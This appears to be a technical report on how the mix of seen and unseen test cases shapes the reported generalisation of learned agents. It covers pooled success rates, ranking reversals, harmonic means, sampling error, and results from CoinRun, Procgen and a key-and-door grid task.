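# How matched and mixed test cases change the reported generalisation of learned agents

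## What matched and mixed tests are

Matched and mixed tests are two ways of choosing the cases used to score a learned agent, a program that acts step by step and acquired its behaviour through training. A matched test contains only kinds of case that occurred in training, while a mixed test also includes kinds that did not. The same agent can do well on a matched test and much worse on a mixed one, so a score means little without a description of the test. The choice of test matters most when researchers claim that an agent generalises, i.e. that it copes with situations beyond its training.

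### An agent that opens doors

DoorKey is a small grid puzzle used in research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial, error and reward. The agent must fetch a key, unlock a door of the same colour and walk to a goal square. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a version in which the agent sees only part of the grid and has five actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. The agent receives a reward only if it reaches the goal after opening the door.

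The agent's *policy* is the rule it learns in training for choosing its next action from what it observes. A *case* is one situation used to test the agent, here a room with its walls, key, door and goal. An *episode* is one attempt at a case, and the *success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the agent completes the task. Testers normally stop all learning before measuring the success rate. The evaluation procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is to freeze the policy, switch off exploratory actions, run several episodes for each scenario and random seed, and then aggregate the results.

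*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) used only red and green keys in its training rooms and kept grey keys for testing. In this setup, a matched test would use rooms with red or green keys, and a mixed test would use rooms with red, green or grey keys. Key colour is the varied feature, so a room with a red or green key is a *seen case* and a room with a grey key is an *unseen case*. For a robot, the varied feature might be an object or a kitchen, and for a language-model agent it might be a software tool.

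"Seen" describes the kind of case, not the individual case. A red-key room whose layout never came up in training is a seen case, because red keys did come up. It is also a *held-out case*, an individual case that training did not use. Much confusion about generalisation comes from mistaking held-out cases for unseen ones. An agent can succeed on thousands of held-out rooms without ever having met an unfamiliar key.

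The *test regime* is the rule for which cases enter a test and in what proportions. A test in which one key in ten is grey and a test in which one key in two is grey are both mixed, but their regimes differ. Testers often report the result of a mixed test as a *pooled success rate*, a single figure for seen and unseen episodes together.

Two baselines help interpret these figures. The *random floor* is the score of an agent that acts at random on the same test cases. A *scripted reference* is a simple hand-written policy, run on the same test to show how little the test requires. A script for DoorKey can be very short. The rules in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* amount to picking up a key that matches the door if the agent isn't already carrying one, unlocking the door when it holds a key of the door's colour, and then heading for the goal. The rules compare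 colours without naming any, so they would apply to grey keys unchanged.

### Other uses of the same words

In this report, "matched keys" means that every key in the test is of a kind that also appeared in training. The term is not standard, and some papers use it for shared random seeds. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) compares language-model agents with and without a defence against attacks. Its "key" is a random value that determines the order in which an agent sees its tools, and "matched keys" means that agents with and without the defence run under the same values. Its "matched test" is a significance test on the resulting differences. Programmers of simulated worlds also use "key" for a random-number key. In the code of *NAVIX* (2024), a fast version of the MiniGrid family of grid worlds, the variable "key" used to reset a level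 named KeyCorridor is a random-number key, not one that opens a door.

"Matching" also has an everyday sense. The DoorKey instruction in *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) begins "Collect the matching key", meaning the key that fits the door. A grey key can fit a grey door even if that kind of key never appeared in training.

The word "matched" on its own has a closer precedent in language research. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced sentence pairs from ten genres of English, only five of which appear in its training set. Test examples from those five genres are "matched", and examples from the other five are "mismatched". A mixed test, unlike the mismatched set, combines familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test case.

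The meaning of "unseen" also varies between papers. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of language-model agents, describes new tasks within the training environment as both "unseen" and "in-domain". *Multi$^2$* (2026) classifies tasks by their template, the general form of a goal. A task with a held-out template is out-of-distribution, while a task with a familiar template is in-distribution even if the agent starts elsewhere and the objects have moved. A new task in a familiar environment can therefore be in-domain in the first paper and out-of-distribution in the second, so a reader has to check which feature each paper varied.

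### Four test settings

Four settings often go under the single name of a generalisation test.

| Setting | Example with keys | Matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases replayed | The same red-key and green-key rooms as in training | Yes |
| New cases from the same source | New layouts, again with red or green keys | Yes |
| New combinations of familiar features | Red keys in large rooms, after training with red keys only in small rooms and green keys only in large ones | No, if the claim concerns the combination |
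| Features or sizes outside the training range | Grey keys, or rooms larger than any in training | No |

For a long time, reinforcement learning researchers normally tested policies on the cases used to train them. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review work on policies that face new environments without further training. They point out that common benchmarks, such as the Atari games, scored a policy in the exact environment it had trained in, and that these policies often failed when only the random seed changed. Testing on the training cases cannot distinguish a policy that has learned to use keys from one that has memorised a route through each room.

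Testing on new cases from the same source removes that doubt. Kirk and colleagues think this should be the standard evaluation throughout reinforcement learning, but they consider it a weak test of generalisation because it checks for little beyond memorising. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera do not establish generalisation beyond those conditions. Splitting recorded episodes at random may leave the same objects, scenes and instructions in both the training and test sets. New values of measurable features, such as length or weight, also belong to this setting if they fall within the training range.

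New combinations are harder to classify. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a language example in which a model trains on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" and is tested on "jump twice and turn left". The training data covers the parts and the rules for joining them, but not this combination. Kirk and colleagues describe a physical example in which training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination, whereas a test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range.

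Whether a new combination counts as matched depends on which feature the tester varies. If the tester varies only key colour, a red key in a large room is a seen case. If the claim is that the agent can handle any familiar key in any familiar room, the varied feature is the pair of colour and room size, so the case is unseen. This stricter reading is safer when a result is used to support a claim about combinations.

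These distinctions have large effects, at least for image classifiers. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models to name attributes such as shape, size and colour, and varied how closely the test images resembled the training images. Almost every model was perfect on new images from the same source. None generalised properly to attribute values absent from training, and accuracy on new combinations mostly rose with their similarity to the training data. The failure on absent values does not apply directly to agents, because a classifier has to produce a label that never occurred in its training, whereas an agent can pick up a grey key without naming its colour. Kirk and colleagues still rank new values of an unordered feature, such as a colour scheme, among the hardest cases for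 standard reinforcement learning.

### The context and the generalisation gap

A decision process describes a task mathematically by its possible states, the actions, the reward, and the chances of moving from one state to another. A contextual decision process adds a context, *c*, which fixes the case and can change only between episodes. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context. In the key task, *c* is the layout and the key colour together. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, *c* is the seed number that generates a level. Kirk and colleagues give the usual procedure for Procgen as training on 200 fixed seeds and testing on the full range.

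Training draws contexts from one distribution, *p*_train(*c*), and testing draws them from another, *p*_test(*c*). Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, state the aim in this form: learn from the training distribution, then do as well as possible on the evaluation distribution without retraining. Write *s*(π, *c*) for the probability that policy π completes the case with context *c*. The expected success rate under a distribution *p* is the average of these probabilities, each weighted by how often its case comes up:

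*S*(π, *p*) = Σ *p*(*c*) × *s*(π, *c*), summed over all contexts *c*.

The *generalisation gap* is performance on training cases minus performance on test cases:

*G*(π) = *S*(π, *p*_train) − *S*(π, *p*_test).

The survey by Kirk and colleagues defines the generalisation gap using expected reward instead of success rate. The two definitions agree if the agent earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

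Suppose a policy trained in rooms with red and green keys completes 95% of episodes in those rooms, 92% in held-out rooms with the same key colours, and 40% in rooms with grey keys. The gap from training performance is 3 percentage points for held-out seen cases and 55 points for unseen cases. Both figures are correct, so a report of a gap has to state which test cases it used. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of test case in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. They sample 20 contexts for training, 20 others for testing within the training range and 20 more outside it, and they average the return separately for each set.

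A small gap does not by itself show that an agent generalises well. Kirk and colleagues note that the gap is always zero when the training and test cases are identical, and that a random policy probably has a gap of zero too. Unfamiliar test cases may also happen to be easier than the training cases, which would shrink the gap. The researchers recommend reporting the gap only alongside test performance.

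In this notation, "matched" differs from *in-distribution*, which describes cases drawn from the same source as the training cases and with the same frequencies. If an agent trains on equal numbers of red and green keys, a test with nine red keys for every green one is matched because both colours are familiar, but *out-of-distribution* because the frequencies have changed. A test with any proportion of grey keys is also out-of-distribution.

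### Why agents differ from classifiers

Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its policy helps determine which states it meets. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a policy that learns by copying an expert and errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over *T* steps, it can make up to *T*²ε mistakes on average, because a single error may lead to states missing from the expert's demonstrations. For an episode of 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that bound is 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors had no influence on later states. The bound is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the episode's length.

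A policy's habits can make it fail even without an initial error. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, describes a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its location and whether it holds the key. In training it always starts beside the key, so whenever it is well along the corridor it already has the key, and it can learn to rely on location alone. If a test starts such an agent at the far end, it heads for the door without the key. This test is matched with respect to the key but not the starting position. Suau's experiments in three simple environments show that the failure depends on the training method. Agents whose updates used the estimated value of each action failed away from their usual paths, while agents whose updates compared that value with the average for the state coped well.

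*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) reports a similar failure in a maze where a coloured signal at the start indicates the correct goal. The trained agents took a different path for each colour and could then ignore the signal, because their location also indicated the correct goal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, performance dropped, even though the agents could have reached the same positions in the original maze.

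In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) describe a further difference between agents and classifiers, which arises from what limited training leaves unknown. An agent trained in only a few conditions is in effect acting with part of the situation hidden from it, even when it can observe the whole state. They argue that methods from supervised learning, which is how most classifiers are trained, do not deal with this uncertainty.

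For the key-and-door agent, a colour label describes the room at the start of an episode, and later states may still be unfamiliar. A grey key might make the agent hesitate once and recover, or take a wrong turn that spoils the rest of the episode. This raises the questions of why the same policy scores differently on matched and mixed tests, what we can conclude about generalisation from a matched score, and how to report both results so that readers can compare them.

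## How the proportion of unseen cases sets the overall score

A pooled success rate is a weighted average of an agent's success rates on seen and unseen cases. The tester sets the weights by choosing how many cases of each kind to include, so the pooled rate can rise or fall without any change in the agent.

### The mixture formula

Suppose a mixed test has *n*ₛ episodes with seen keys and *n*ᵤ episodes with unseen keys, and the agent completes *k*ₛ of the first and *k*ᵤ of the second. Its success rates are *s* = *k*ₛ/*n*ₛ on seen cases and *u* = *k*ᵤ/*n*ᵤ on unseen cases. The share of seen cases in the test is *w* = *n*ₛ/(*n*ₛ + *n*ᵤ). The pooled success rate is all successes divided by all episodes:

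*P* = (*k*ₛ + *k*ᵤ)/(*n*ₛ + *n*ᵤ) = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *u*.

A matched test has *w* = 1, so *P* = *s* and the agent's success on unseen keys does not affect the result. The formula is equivalent to *P* = *s* − (1 − *w*)(*s* − *u*), so each increase of 0.1 in the proportion of unseen cases lowers *P* by a tenth of the difference between *s* and *u*.

The formula assumes that *s* and *u* stay the same when *w* changes. This assumption is reasonable for a frozen policy that starts each episode afresh, but it fails if the agent carries memory between episodes or if the tester adds grey-key rooms that are harder than the earlier ones.

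### How two agents can change places

For example, Agent A might open 95% of doors with familiar keys (*s*) but only 35% with unfamiliar ones (*u*), while Agent B might open 80% with familiar keys and 60% with unfamiliar ones.

| Share of seen cases (*w*) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (matched test) | 95% | 80% |
| 80% | 83% | 76% |
| 62.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 65% | 70% |
| 0% (unseen cases only) | 35% | 60% |

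A wins the matched test by 15 points and B wins the even mixture by 5. They tie where A's advantage on seen cases exactly offsets B's advantage on unseen ones:

*w*\* = (*u*_B − *u*_A) / [(*s*_A − *s*_B) + (*u*_B − *u*_A)] = 0.25/(0.15 + 0.25) = 0.625.

Such a reversal requires each agent to be better on one kind of case. If one agent is better on both kinds, it leads at every value of *w*, provided the two agents take the same test.

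When agents are tested on different mixtures of seen and unseen cases, the worse agent can get the higher overall score. Suppose a third agent, C, completes 75% of seen cases and 50% of unseen cases, which makes it worse than B on both. C scores 72.5% on a test with 90% seen cases, while B scores 70% on an even mixture. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which the ranking of two image classifiers reversed between seen and unseen classes. The images were computer-drawn birds in 50 classes, each a unique combination of five body parts, and 10 classes were kept out of training. Every part of a held-out bird appeared on some bird in training, so only the combinations were new. A model that judged all the parts from the whole image was right on 69.6% of images from seen classes and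 8.7% from unseen ones. A model that judged each part from its own cropped image scored 60.5% and 67.8%. The first model had partly learned which parts go together, so on a new combination it often predicted a part that had accompanied the others in training instead of the one in the picture.

With these figures, the two models tie at *w* = 0.87. On a test with 95% seen classes, the whole-image model would score 67% and the other model 61%. Ngo and colleagues' own test sets each have 1,000 images from seen classes and 2,100 from unseen ones. If they pooled the two groups, the whole-image model would score 28% and the other model 65%. They avoid this problem by reporting accuracy on seen and unseen classes separately.

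Rankings also reverse in robot benchmarks, though the causes are harder to separate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands, cites Bench2Dex, a set of two-handed tasks. The policy that leads in the standard layouts loses its lead when the layouts change in two ways at once, and its completion rate falls from about half of its attempts to about a fifth. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rankings on varied tasks without task-specific training did not reliably predict rankings after each policy had trained on 100 demonstrations per task. The policies' training changed in that comparison as well as the test, so the mixture formula alone can't explain the result.

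### What a pooled rate leaves open

A reader who knows only *P* and *w* usually can't recover *u*. Rearranging the formula gives *u* = (*P* − *w* × *s*)/(1 − *w*), and *s* may be anything from 0 to 1. The possible values of *u* are therefore

max(0, (*P* − *w*)/(1 − *w*)) ≤ *u* ≤ min(1, *P*/(1 − *w*)).

If *P* is 65% on an even mixture, *u* can be anywhere from 30% to 100%. At 30%, the agent opens all the doors that have familiar keys and 30% of those that have unfamiliar keys. At 100%, the two rates are swapped. If we assume that the agent does at least as well on seen cases as on unseen ones, *u* can't exceed *P*, so the range narrows to between 30% and 65%. This assumption is usually sensible, but the cropped-image model of Ngo and colleagues does better on unseen cases.

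The range widens as the share of seen cases in the test grows. The lower limit is above zero only if *P* exceeds *w*, and the upper limit is below 100% only if *P* is less than 1 − *w*. When 80% of the cases are seen, any pooled rate between 20% and 80% is compatible with every possible value of *u*. Agent A's 83% on that test implies only that it completes at least 15% of the unseen cases.

If a paper publishes the seen-case score *s* alongside the pooled score *P* and the share of seen cases *w*, readers can calculate the unseen-case score *u*. They can also calculate it from a second test of the same agent with a different known mixture, since the two pooled scores differ by (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*s* − *u*). For example, Agent A scores 83% when 80% of cases are seen and 65% when 50% are. Dividing the 18-point fall by the 0.3 change in *w* gives *s* − *u* = 60 points, so *s* = 95% and *u* = 35%.

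Even the difference *s* − *u* is ambiguous by itself. It is 60 points for A and 20 for B. Of that 40-point difference, 25 points come from B's greater success with unseen keys and 15 from its lower success with seen ones. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about the generalisation gap, which a method can narrow simply by performing worse in training.

### Several keys in one episode

In many tasks, unfamiliar features can cause failure at more than one point. Suppose each episode has three locked doors, each with its own key, and the agent gets through a door 98% of the time with a seen key and 60% of the time with an unseen one. Suppose also that the doors are independent and one failure ends the episode. In a matched test, the agent completes 0.98³ = 94% of episodes. If each key is unseen half the time, the agent gets through a door (0.98 + 0.60)/2 = 79% of the time on average and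 completes 0.79³ = 49% of episodes. With ten doors, the completion rates would be 82% and 9%.

Half of the keys in this mixed test are unseen, but seven episodes in eight contain at least one unseen key. A tester could apply the mixture formula to whole episodes by counting an episode as seen only if all three of its keys are seen. Then *w* = 1/8, *s* = 94% and *u* = 43%, which again gives *P* = 49%. "Half unseen" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says whether it refers to keys or episodes.

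The success rate also depends on how the unseen keys are distributed across episodes. Suppose all three keys are seen in half of the episodes and all three are unseen in the other half. Half of the keys are still unseen, but the success rate is (0.98³ + 0.60³)/2 = 58% instead of 49%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents on long tasks, gives a general expression that covers both arrangements. Let λₜ be the chance that a run first fails at step *t*, given that it has not failed before. The chance of surviving *N* steps is then

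*S*_N = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N).

When each key is drawn independently, the proportion of unseen keys, λ, is 21% at every door. When the keys in an episode are either all seen or all unseen, λ is 21% at the first door, 16% at the second and 12% at the third, because many runs with unseen keys end early. The agent's score can therefore improve over an episode because the harder cases drop out, even if the agent learns nothing along the way.

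Raising a per-step success rate to the power of the number of steps gives only a baseline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calculates that a run with 99% success per step becomes more likely to fail than succeed at 69 steps, but notes that recovery from errors and dependence between steps can make the true figure much higher or lower. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task can be before success drops to a chosen rate *r*. With a constant, independent accuracy *p* per step and no self-correction, the length is ln *r*/ln *p*. For *r* = 50%, that is about 34 doors at 98% per door and just under 3 at 79%.

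Real language models depart from these assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* shows that their step accuracy changes over a long task and that they may correct some of their mistakes. However, correction appears to be uncommon. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often did not recover from them. An unseen key that causes an early mistake may therefore lower the overall score more than the independent-door calculation predicts.

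### Ways to combine the two rates

Testers who want one number per agent have several ways to get it, and the choice can decide which agent comes first.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over episodes, 80% seen | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Equal average of the two groups | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Worst group | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| Harmonic mean, 2*su*/(*s* + *u*) | 51.2% | 68.6% |

Pooling favours the agent that does better on the most common kind of case in the test. The pooled rate is the right summary if the tester knows how often unfamiliar keys will appear in use and has built the test to match. If the mixture instead depended on which cases were easy to collect, the pooled rate depends on that too.

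Averaging the groups equally is the same as pooling at *w* = 0.5. A one-point gain in success rate counts the same in either group, however rare unseen cases are in practice. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026) follows the Bench2Dex leaderboard rules, which give each task 50 episodes in its standard layouts and 50 in each of three altered conditions, and list the four results with their mean. The standard layouts therefore have a quarter of the weight in the mean. Pooling would give the same result because every condition has the same number of episodes. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) explains that its pooled rate matches the average over tasks because its episode counts are equal.

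The same choice arises within each group. If 80 of 100 unseen episodes use grey keys and 20 use purple ones, the plain success rate mostly reflects performance with grey keys. Calculating a success rate for each colour and then averaging the two removes the effect of the counts. *Using Fictitious Class Representations to Boost Discriminative Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gives this reason for averaging accuracy by class in image recognition.

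Using the worst group's score as the overall score keeps a bad failure on one kind of case from being hidden, but it discards most of the information. Agent A would score 35% whether it opened 95% or 40% of doors with familiar keys.

The harmonic mean lies between the worst group's score and the equal average. It equals the equal average minus (*s* − *u*)²/(2(*s* + *u*)), so the penalty grows with the square of the difference between *s* and *u*. The penalty is 13.8 points for A and 1.4 for B. An agent can't make up for weakness on unseen cases by perfecting the seen ones. If A never failed with a familiar key, its harmonic mean would rise only from 51.2% to 51.9%.

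Testers adopted this measure in research on zero-shot learning, in which an image classifier must recognise classes it has no training pictures of, usually from a description such as a list of attributes. Tests in this field used to contain only unseen classes. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, objected that objects from seen classes are usually more common in the world. They argued for generalised zero-shot learning, in which the test images come from both seen and unseen classes and the classifier must choose among all of them. On animal photographs, one method recognised 73.4% of images from unseen classes when it could choose only among those classes, and 0.4% when it could choose among all classes. Its accuracy on images from seen classes was 81.0% whether it chose among seen classes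 only or among all classes.

Chao and colleagues did not report a single overall accuracy because an average of two such unequal rates might mislead. They instead subtracted an adjustable amount from the classifier's scores for seen classes, recorded both accuracies at each setting, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A footnote suggests an "F-score" of the two accuracies for anyone who wants a single setting, and the usual F-score is a harmonic mean. *Predicting Visual Exemplars of Unseen Classes for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) describes the area as a more complete measure and the harmonic mean as a simpler one. A frozen agent generally has no comparable setting that trades accuracy on seen cases for accuracy on unseen ones, so it gives only one point on the curve.

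Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, made the harmonic mean part of a common protocol for the field. Their objection to the ordinary average was that a very high accuracy on seen classes could dominate it. Three of their results on animal photographs illustrate the problem:

| Method | Seen | Unseen | Equal average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNC | 87.3% | 8.9% | 48.1% | 16.2% |
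| ALE | 76.1% | 16.8% | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| DAP | 88.7% | 0.0% | 44.4% | 0.0% |

SYNC beats ALE on the equal average but loses clearly on the harmonic mean. DAP recognised no unseen animals, yet its equal average is within four points of SYNC's. In an extended version of *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) ranked 13 methods over five datasets and found that the ranking on seen classes differed from the ranking on unseen ones. The ranking by harmonic mean followed the one on unseen classes, where the methods were weakest.

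The harmonic mean rewards balance, but it is less suited to predicting success in use because it corresponds to a different mixture of cases for each agent. It equals the pooled rate at *w* = *u*/(*s* + *u*), which is 27% seen cases for A and 43% for B. It therefore does not estimate how often both agents would succeed on any one set of doors.

### Sampling error

All the rates so far have been exact, whereas a tester has only a limited number of episodes. If the episodes are independent, the standard errors are

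SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*ₛ), SE(*u*) = √(*u*(1 − *u*)/*n*ᵤ), SE(*s* − *u*) = √(SE(*s*)² + SE(*u*)²).

The range within about two standard errors of the estimate covers the true value in roughly 95% of repeated tests. Suppose A and B each attempt 160 seen cases and 40 unseen ones, and score exactly at their true rates.

| Estimate ± one standard error, in percentage points | Agent A | Agent B |
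|---|---|---|
| Seen cases, *s* | 95 ± 1.7 | 80 ± 3.2 |
| Unseen cases, *u* | 35 ± 7.5 | 60 ± 7.7 |
| Difference, *s* − *u* | 60 ± 7.7 | 20 ± 8.4 |
| Pooled rate, *P* | 83 ± 2.0 | 76 ± 3.0 |

The pooled rates look precise because the noisy unseen episodes contribute only a fifth of each. The rates on unseen keys alone are more than twice as uncertain. B's lead on unseen cases is 25 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 46. If the testers repeated the test, they would find a statistically significant lead only about two times in three. If two agents had true rates of 50% and 60% on unseen keys, testing each on 40 episodes would give a significant result about one time in seven.

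Published calculations for robots give similar numbers. According to *Physical AI*, a tester needs about 356 independent trials per policy for an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Abuelsamen calculates that telling 50% from 70% takes about 93 trials per policy. Running both policies from the same starting conditions reduces this to 57 matched pairs, if the policies get different results in 30% of the pairs. With 40 trials before a change in conditions and 40 after, an observed fall in success rate from 50% to 30% is still compatible with no real fall.

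Actual tests are often much smaller. Among the robot-hand papers in Abuelsamen's survey that report the number of real trials per result, the most common number is 10. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, estimates that at a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin is about 30 percentage points either way for 10 trials and about 10 points for 100. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2024) compare a policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) with one that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). These results are still consistent with no difference between the policies. Ten times as many trials with the same success rates would be enough to distinguish them.

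The simple standard error is unreliable for success rates near 0% or 100%. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, with 25 trials per task, it reaches 10 points for rates near 50% but is zero for a policy that succeeded every time, even though 25 successes don't prove that the policy never fails. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable at these extremes, is 87% to 100% for that result. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson intervals for 10 trials, which run from 72% to 100% for ten successes and from 31% to 83% for six.

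A tester can reduce the standard error of *s* − *u* without running more episodes by replacing some seen cases with unseen ones. If A's 200 episodes consisted of 63 seen and 137 unseen cases, the standard error would fall from 7.7 to 4.9 points. The test doesn't have to use the same proportions as the summary, because the mixture formula gives the pooled rate for any *w* once *s* and *u* are known.

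However, more episodes with the same grey key will not show how well the agent handles unfamiliar colours in general. Suppose the 40 unseen episodes use four new colours, ten episodes each, and the agent's true success rate varies between colours with a standard deviation of 20 points. As an estimate of A's success rate on new colours in general, *u* then has a standard error of about 12 points instead of 7.5. Most of that error would remain even with a thousand episodes per colour. Abuelsamen therefore counts objects rather than trials for claims about unseen objects, and calculates that a margin of 10 points requires about 93 objects. Of the 40 papers in the survey that give a number of unseen objects, half used ten or fewer.

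## Experiments with held-out levels and new keys in games

Games with computer-generated levels let a tester measure success on seen and unseen cases separately. A program can produce thousands of levels, and the tester can hold some back from training and change one feature at a time, such as the colour of a key. The same trained agent then plays both seen and unseen levels.

### How many levels an agent needs

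CoinRun is a simple platform game that OpenAI released in 2018 to test agents on levels outside their training set. The agent starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. It dies if it touches an obstacle, and the coin is the only reward. A seed number determines each level, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited number of levels. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers used a common three-layer network and a deeper one. They averaged scores over 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. An agent either gets the coin or doesn't, so the scores can be read as percentages of levels completed.

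| Training levels | Three-layer: training / new | Gap | Deeper: training / new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 |

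(The gaps are calculated before rounding.)

The test is matched because one generator made all the levels, yet agents trained on 100 levels still lost about 33 points on it. They had plenty of opportunity to memorise those levels. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, gives an average episode length of 100 steps, so 256 million steps amount to roughly 26,000 attempts at each of 100 levels. With 16,000 levels, agents get about 160 attempts at each.

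As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the gap between training and held-out scores fell by 31 points for the three-layer network, but a third of that came from lower scores on the training levels. The deeper network lost only about one point on its training levels, so nearly all of the reduction in its gap came from better play on new levels.

The number of training levels needed for an agent to generalise depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues also trained the deeper network, with a memory component added, on random mazes in which the agent sees only the area around it. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, a gap of 12 percentage points, whereas CoinRun had almost no gap. The gap disappeared with 128,000 training mazes.

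The way an agent learns also affects how many levels it needs. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to imitate people playing two Procgen games. In maze, a mouse looks for cheese, and in heist, the agent collects coloured keys and opens the matching locks to reach a gem. Twenty volunteers played 200 levels of each game twice, once seeing the whole level and once "blindfolded", with everything hidden except a small area around their character. The recordings showed the whole level both times, so the two sets of demonstrations differed only in how people had played. Blindfolded players had to explore, and in one set of 100 mazes they took 52 steps on average, compared with 29 when the whole level was visible.

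On the demonstrated levels, both agents came close to the maximum score in both games. On new levels, the agent that imitated blindfolded players kept improving as training went on, while the score of the agent trained on ordinary demonstrations fell slightly. In an experiment with 100 mazes and 2,000 demonstrations of each type, the blindfolded players' imitator scored 6.4 on new mazes and the other agent scored 3.4, where reaching the cheese is worth 10. Because the blindfolded demonstrations were longer and so contained more data, the researchers also trained a third agent on 4,608 ordinary demonstrations, which together had slightly more steps than the blindfolded set. It scored 3.7.

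Heist is a test with matched keys in which only the layouts are new, so an agent can fail it for reasons unrelated to keys. Keys and Chests, another game with keys, raises the separate problem of identifying the agent's goal. The scores also need to be compared with those of a random agent. Zisselman and colleagues note that until recently methods had improved only slightly on a random walk in Maze and Heist, and a 2026 study examines random play in Procgen more closely.

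They also prove an upper bound on how far an imitating agent falls short of optimal play across all levels. One term of the bound grows with √(*I*/*m*), where *m* is the number of demonstrated levels and *I* measures how much the demonstrator's play depends on information about the particular level. Cutting *I* to a quarter therefore reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many levels. Another term grows when the demonstrator plays poorly, so hiding too much information from the demonstrator can raise the bound.

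The researchers saw both effects when a real robot learned to insert pegs from demonstrations with two shapes. After ordinary demonstrations, it succeeded in 71% and 67% of attempts with the training shapes and in 20% and 17% with two new shapes. When the demonstrators could not see the shape of the hole, the robot succeeded in at least 96% of attempts with each of the four shapes. When the researchers added heavy visual noise to the demonstrators' view, the demonstrators succeeded in only 58% of attempts and the robot in 21% to 54%.

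### An unfamiliar key colour

Sonar and colleagues trained agents in 48 rooms on a 5 × 5 grid, half with red keys and half with green. They kept grey keys out of training and scored the agents separately on each of the three colours. An agent that reaches the goal after *t* steps earns 1 − 0.9*t*/250, and one that runs out of time after 250 steps earns nothing.

The researchers compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, with their own invariant policy optimization (IPO). PPO trained one policy on all the rooms together. IPO trained a separate policy for each key colour, and the agent acted on the average of their outputs. Training alternated between the colours, adjusting the red-key policy so that the average did well with red keys, then adjusting the green-key policy so that it did well with green keys. The aim was to find a shared rule that was best for every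 training colour, which should discourage the agent from relying on colour.

The first three rows below give the average rewards over ten training runs. The pooled rows apply the mixture formula to them.

| Test | PPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Red keys | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Green keys | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Grey keys | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Pooled, one key in ten grey | 0.926 | 0.931 |
| Pooled, one key in three grey | 0.893 | 0.910 |
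| Pooled, half the keys grey | 0.870 | 0.895 |

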